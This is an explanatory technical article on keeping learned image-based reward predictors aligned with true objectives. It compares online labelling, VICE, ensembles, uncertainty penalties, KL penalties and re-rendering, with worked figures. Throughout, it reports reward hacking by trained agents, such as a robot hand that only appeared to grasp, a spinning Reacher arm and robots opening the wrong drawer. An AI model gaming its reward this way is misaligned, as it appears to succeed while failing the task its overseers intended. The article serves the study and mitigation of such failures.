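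A good first experiment would use small grid worlds, where the matrix M identifies exactly which data distributions are unsafe, and count how often an ordinary convolutional network trained on unsafe data leads to a bad policy. If bad policies were rare and stayed rare in larger environments, the theorems would matter little in normal practice. If they became more common as the number of possible behaviours grew, a low held-out error would be least reassuring for the most capable agents.

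## What keeps a predicted reward close to the true objective?

Some remedies give the predictor information it lacks, such as new labels or a better view of the scene. Others make the agent rely less on the predictor without correcting its errors.

### Labelling what the agent does now

Online labelling corrects exploitable errors in the predicted reward because an agent repeats behaviour that exploits them, so the behaviour soon appears in the clips and the judge can mark it as bad. The agent therefore supplies examples that fool the reward predictor, and Ibarz and colleagues compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples built to fool it.

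Correction is delayed because the judge sees few clips in each round. The full schedule spreads 6,300 comparisons over 500 rounds of training, which is about 25 clips per round at two clips per comparison. If 1% of the agent's clips show an exploit, the chance that the judge sees at least one in a given round is 1 − 0.99²⁵ = 22%. At 10% of clips, it is 93%. The judge therefore usually won't notice an error until the agent exploits it fairly often. The judge also makes fewer comparisons as training goes on, so late errors last longer. In a game, this delay lowers the score somewhat, but it is a serious weakness if the behaviour must not happen even once.

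The best evidence for online labelling is that frozen predictors led to collapses in three of nine Atari games where online labelling did not. At the 2017 rate of about 1,000 judgements an hour, 6,800 comparisons take only around seven hours, but a judge has to be available for the whole training run. Demonstrations reduce the number of comparisons needed. With demonstrations and the automatic labels made from them, 3,400 comparisons produced a higher normalised score in the worst of the nine games than 6,800 comparisons alone produced in the median game.

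Luo and colleagues tried a related approach on the drawer task, using labels from earlier training runs. They trained a small success classifier, a weighted sum of 256 camera features followed by a sigmoid, on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. Most came from development runs, including attempts by policies already optimised against a learned reward. They then froze the classifier and trained new policies from their second starting policy.

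| Reward during training | Runs | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Small classifier | 6 | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer multiplied by the classifier | 5 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

The classifier did as well alone as it did combined with Robometer, so Robometer's 4 billion parameters added nothing measurable here. These runs don't show how much of the benefit came from labelling optimised behaviour and how much came from having labels for this exact task. The classifier is also useless for any other task.

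Online labelling brings the predictor closer to the judge's opinion, which helps only as far as that opinion matches the true objective. It can't correct an error that the judge shares. OpenAI's judges, for example, approved a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A judge whose aims differ from the true objective causes the same problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judge labelled new behaviour throughout training, and the agent still became passive.

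### Using the agent's own images as failures

A success classifier needs training images of both success and failure, and the failures have to cover everything the robot might do. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot found an unusual arm position that was missing from the training images, and the classifier gave that position a success probability of 1.0 even though the robot had not completed the task.

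Singh and his collaborators developed VICE (variational inverse control with events) to collect the missing failures automatically. The user provides only images of the finished task, and training alternates between the policy and the classifier:

1. Start with a random classifier and a random policy.
2. Hold the classifier fixed and train the policy on its predicted probability of success.
3. Hold the policy fixed and train the classifier to output 1 for the user's goal images and 0 for images from the agent's own attempts.
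4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier can't tell the two sets apart.

In step 3, the odd arm position would enter the training set as a failure, and its predicted reward would drop without anyone having to label it.

But step 3 also labels the agent's real successes as failures. Suppose the classifier trains on 100 goal images and 100 of the agent's images. If a kind of image appears *a* times among the goal images and *b* times among the agent's, the loss is lowest when the classifier outputs *a*/(*a* + *b*) for it. An exploit that appears only in the agent's images correctly gets 0. If the agent's successes look just like the goal images, the output for success is 100/101 = 0.99 when the agent succeeds once, 0.67 when it succeeds 50 times and 0.5 when it always succeeds. Success still scores above failure, but by about half as much once the agent always succeeds.

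A worse case is a real success that doesn't resemble any goal image. In one of Singh's tasks, the robot puts a book into any empty slot on a shelf. If every goal image showed the left slot filled, a book in the right slot would appear only among the agent's images. The classifier would learn to output 0 for it, and the robot would avoid a correct solution. PROGRESSOR's push-back, described earlier, probably did similar harm on an easy reaching task.

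VICE also needs thousands of goal images. Its successor, VICE-RAQ, starts with about 80 and gets more labels from the user. It uses the classifier's probabilities to pick images from the robot's own experience, and the user labels each one as a success or a failure. Images labelled as successes become positive examples, which should also reduce how often the robot is punished for succeeding.

On a physical robot, VICE-RAQ learned to push a mug onto a coaster in slightly over an hour with 25 questions. Shelving a book and draping a cloth over a box each took less than four hours and fewer than 75 questions. A learned reward was useful for the cloth task because a hand-written reward for moving the gripper towards the goal made the robot move in a straight line, which can't drape a cloth. Singh reports training times and numbers of questions but no success rates, so the results are good evidence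 that the method can work on a real robot but tell us little about its reliability.

### Several predictors instead of one

Christiano and colleagues averaged an ensemble of three predictors in 2017, but an agent can also treat disagreement between predictors as a warning and use a reward below their mean. If three predictors give a behaviour 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their mean is 0.4. The agent could instead use the minimum, 0.1, or subtract the standard deviation from the mean. The standard deviation is √((0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3²)/3) = 0.36, which gives a reward of 0.04.

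The table compares this behaviour, A, with two others.

| Behaviour | Three predictions | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If only A and B are available, A ranks higher by the mean, while B ranks higher by the minimum and the penalised mean. The two cautious rules give the right choice if the 0.9 is an error, but the wrong one if A is a new and better way of doing the task that only one predictor scores correctly. If C's true reward is 0 and all three predictors make the same error, every rule selects C.

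The members of an ensemble are likely to share mistakes because they usually train on the same labels. They differ only in their random starting weights and perhaps in which labels each one samples. Their predictions may differ where the labels don't settle what the reward should be, but if the judges approved a fake grasp, every member learns to reward it.

Suppose each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of the average of n members then has variance

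σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With ρ = 0.5, three members reduce the variance by a third, and no number of members can reduce it by more than half. Disagreement between members reflects only the part of their error that they don't share.

Even when predictors disagree, the disagreement may be too small to help. The Reacher arm, for example, learned to spin because speed happened to correlate with reward. If three predictors picked up the same correlation and added 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 per unit of speed, they would add 2.4, 3.0 and 3.6 at a speed of 300. The minimum would still be 2.4 and the mean minus the spread would be 2.5, so spinning would still get a high predicted reward. The penalty would have to be more than six times the spread to cancel the error.

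Hong and colleagues found that combining predictors built in different ways, which might avoid shared mistakes, helped only partly with image generators. When trained on the human-preference score HPS alone, the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro scored 0.45 for realism on the WISE benchmark. Adding an object detector raised the score to 0.48, but the images still had distorted objects and limbs.

The researchers then built a reward for this flaw. They prompted a vision-language model to judge whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and used a program to refine the prompt with about 200 labelled images. The new reward scored the clean image higher in 161 of 202 test pairs, compared with 108 for HPS. Adding it to HPS raised realism to 0.58, though the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Adding the new reward helped far more than adding another reward that couldn't detect the flaw.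 A language model scored the benchmark results, however, so people might rate the improvement differently.

### How good is the evidence for uncertainty penalties?

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports a much larger effect. The method trains five value estimates and also measures disagreement among three simulated annotators. It then picks the action with the highest

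μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where μ is the average value estimate, σₘ is the spread of the estimates and σₕ is the spread of the annotators' scores. With the published settings of λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action with a value of 0.4 and a model spread of 0.44 scores 0.4/1.44 = 0.28 if the annotators agree. (The 0.44 is the spread of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 when the formula divides by n − 1, as Singha's does.) An action with a certain value of 0.35 would win.

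The formula has a flaw when values are negative: division moves the score towards zero, so uncertainty makes bad actions look better. For example, an action with a value of −1 and a model spread of 1 scores −0.5, which beats an action with a value of −0.8 and no spread. Singha proves that the penalty works properly only for positive values, but the test environments subtract 0.1 from the reward at every step, which can make values negative.

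The headline result is a 93.6% reduction in visits to trap squares, which pay an observed reward but are bad under the true one. In a 10×10 grid with three traps, visits fell from about 4,290 with a standard agent to 274. There are several reasons to be cautious:

- The simulated annotators are noisier on trap squares, with a standard deviation of 1.0 for the noisiest annotator there and 0.2 elsewhere. Their disagreement therefore marks the traps by design. Real judges may agree about a convincing fake.
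- The ensemble estimates values, not rewards, and none of the tests use images.
- On the 6×6 grid, the agent's true return is −4.0. An agent that wandered for all 40 steps without reaching the goal or a trap would get exactly that, so it may have learned to avoid traps without learning the task.
- Some figures don't agree. The gap between observed and true return appears as 3.2, but the returns themselves, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. For the 10×10 grid, trap visits by the new method over the last 100 episodes appear as 10 in one table and 274 in another.

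On the small grid, measuring both kinds of uncertainty without using them reduced trap visits only slightly, from 16.2 to 13.5. Penalising only disagreement between the value estimates reduced them to 4. This suggests that the penalty can reduce trap visits even without help from the annotators, but it is little evidence that the penalty would work for convolutional reward predictors, whose errors come from shared training images.

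### Staying near the initial policy

Penalising KL divergence from the initial policy, or stopping training early, keeps the agent close to its initial behaviour. Neither method requires knowing what might go wrong, but Fluri and colleagues proved that a large enough error in the predicted reward can still overcome the penalty.

The drawback is that the agent also improves less. Luo and colleagues measured how far the drawer policies had moved at four points during training with Robometer. The last column shows the increase in wrong-object failures divided by the increase in success.

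| Training rounds | KL divergence per decision | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 | 0.6 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 | 0.5 |

Stopping after 10 rounds would have avoided most of the new failures but also most of the new successes, without improving the trade-off between them. Policies trained on Robometer multiplied by the small classifier moved slightly further, to 2.38, with no increase in wrong-object failures. The problem was therefore the direction in which Robometer pushed the policy, which distance alone doesn't measure.

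Stopping early can make things worse. In the worked example of the reweighting formula, the wrong-drawer rate rises before it falls, so a cautious developer might stop near its peak. Choosing when to stop requires a trusted measure of the failure, which the predictor can't supply.

A weak penalty may have almost no effect. The two GRPO runs in which wrong-object failures took over used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. The selectors trained on Robometer ended an average of 2.07 units of KL divergence from their starting point, where the penalty is only 0.04 × 2.07 = 0.08. GRPO rescales rewards so that a typical difference between attempts is about 1, so the gain from moving to the highest-scoring noise patterns easily outweighed the penalty.

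### Changing what the predictor sees

If a predictor rewards the wrong thing in an image, one option is to remove it. Experimenters did this by painting over the score in Atari games. Luo and colleagues do something similar with objects that the instruction doesn't name. In the drawer task, they give Robometer edited images in which the upper drawer never moves.

After each attempt, the program takes the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames that Robometer receives. It puts every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it was at the start, leaves the robot and the named object alone, and renders the frame again. The same Robometer then scores the new frames with the same instruction. In a wrong-object failure, the robot now appears to pull at a drawer that doesn't move.

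On the initial policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. Three training runs with the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 percentage points and changed wrong-object failures by 1.9 ± 3.7 points. With the original images, those failures had risen by 10.9 points. Re-rendering required no human labelling and gave almost the same results as training on the simulator's own measure of completion.

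In the stacking arrangement where ordinary Robometer training had increased wrong stacks, all three runs with the re-rendered reward ended with none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, drawer policies trained with the re-rendered reward had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training, a difference of 13.3 ± 10.0 percentage points (95% interval). Success was about the same, at 18.3% and 17.5%. The researchers tested the policies trained with the re-rendered reward after the other trials instead of alternating them, so a change in conditions could have affected the comparison.

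The control experiments are convincing about the cause. When the researchers rendered the final state again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. Simpler repairs failed too:

- Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm ruined the drawer task, because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer. Successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.
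- Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" ranked most successes below wrong-object failures, because Robometer hardly distinguishes the two instructions.

The method needs a list of the objects named in the instruction and a simulator that can save, edit and render the full state of the scene. A robot that trains in the real world can't change a past image to show a drawer back in its original position. The method would also give misleading images for tasks in which an unnamed object has to move, such as when a box must be taken off a lid before the lid can be opened. It also doesn't correct other errors, such as rewarding the robot for handling the right object badly.

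In both test tasks, the researchers could have used the simulator's measure of success directly. That made the method easy to evaluate, but in practice, the method is useful for tasks where a simulator provides the positions of the objects and success is hard to define.

### Checking the reward before training

The check by Luo and colleagues described earlier compares the scores of the initial policy's attempts. It can also show whether a repair is likely to work. On the drawer task, the warning sign is a type of failure that scores above the average attempt.

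| Reward | Wrong-object failures, average score | All attempts, average score | Change in wrong-object failures after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | +11.1 |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | +1.9 |
| Small classifier (second starting policy) | 0.05 | 0.12 | −1.2 |

Of the four rewards checked, only the two that failed increased wrong-object failures. The check also works on ordinary video, where a person can sort the attempts by watching them. On 120 real-robot trials by the initial policy, Robometer's reward averaged 0.59 for wrong-object failures, 0.34 for successes and 0.10 across all trials. Nobody trained a policy on the physical robot, so this shows only that Robometer also fails the check on real images.

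A failure has to occur in the sample before anyone can score it. If the initial policy produces a given failure once in every 1,000 attempts, a sample of 512 attempts has only a 40% chance of containing it.

The average can also hide a problem. Suppose wrong-object failures make up 14% of attempts and usually score 0.1, but one in ten of them (1.4% of all attempts) scores 1.0. Their average is 0.19, which passes the check if the overall average is 0.27. If successes make up 17% of attempts and score 0.61, strong optimisation with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the high-scoring failures relative to success by exp(0.39/0.05), or about 2,400. These failures end up about 200 times as common as successes. The check is exact only for weak optimisation, so it makes sense to look at the highest scores too.

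### Matching the remedy to the error

The sources of error identified earlier call for different remedies.

| Source of error | What can help | What won't fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge wants something else | Clearer instructions, or a different judge | More labels from the same judge, ensembles |
| The label omits size or timing | Online labelling, once the agent exploits the gap | Ensembles trained on the same labels |
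| The judge makes random mistakes | More labels, averaging several predictors | Re-rendering |
| The image omits information | Another camera, or depth cues such as OpenAI's white lines | More labels or negatives from the same camera |
| The network learns the wrong feature | Hiding or resetting the feature, labelling examples that break the coincidence | Ensembles whose members all learn the same feature |
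| The training images cover too little | Online labelling, the agent's own images as negatives, uncertainty penalties, staying near the initial policy | More labels on old behaviour |

The pre-training check isn't in the table because it detects errors but doesn't correct them. It can detect several kinds of error, but only if whoever sorts the attempts can recognise the failure.

The problem in the first row is the hardest to deal with. The experience with the Atari judges suggests that clearer instructions may not be enough. In a game, researchers can discover the difference by comparing the predicted reward with the score. Where no score exists, someone other than the judge has to watch the trained agent and decide whether it does what the designers wanted.
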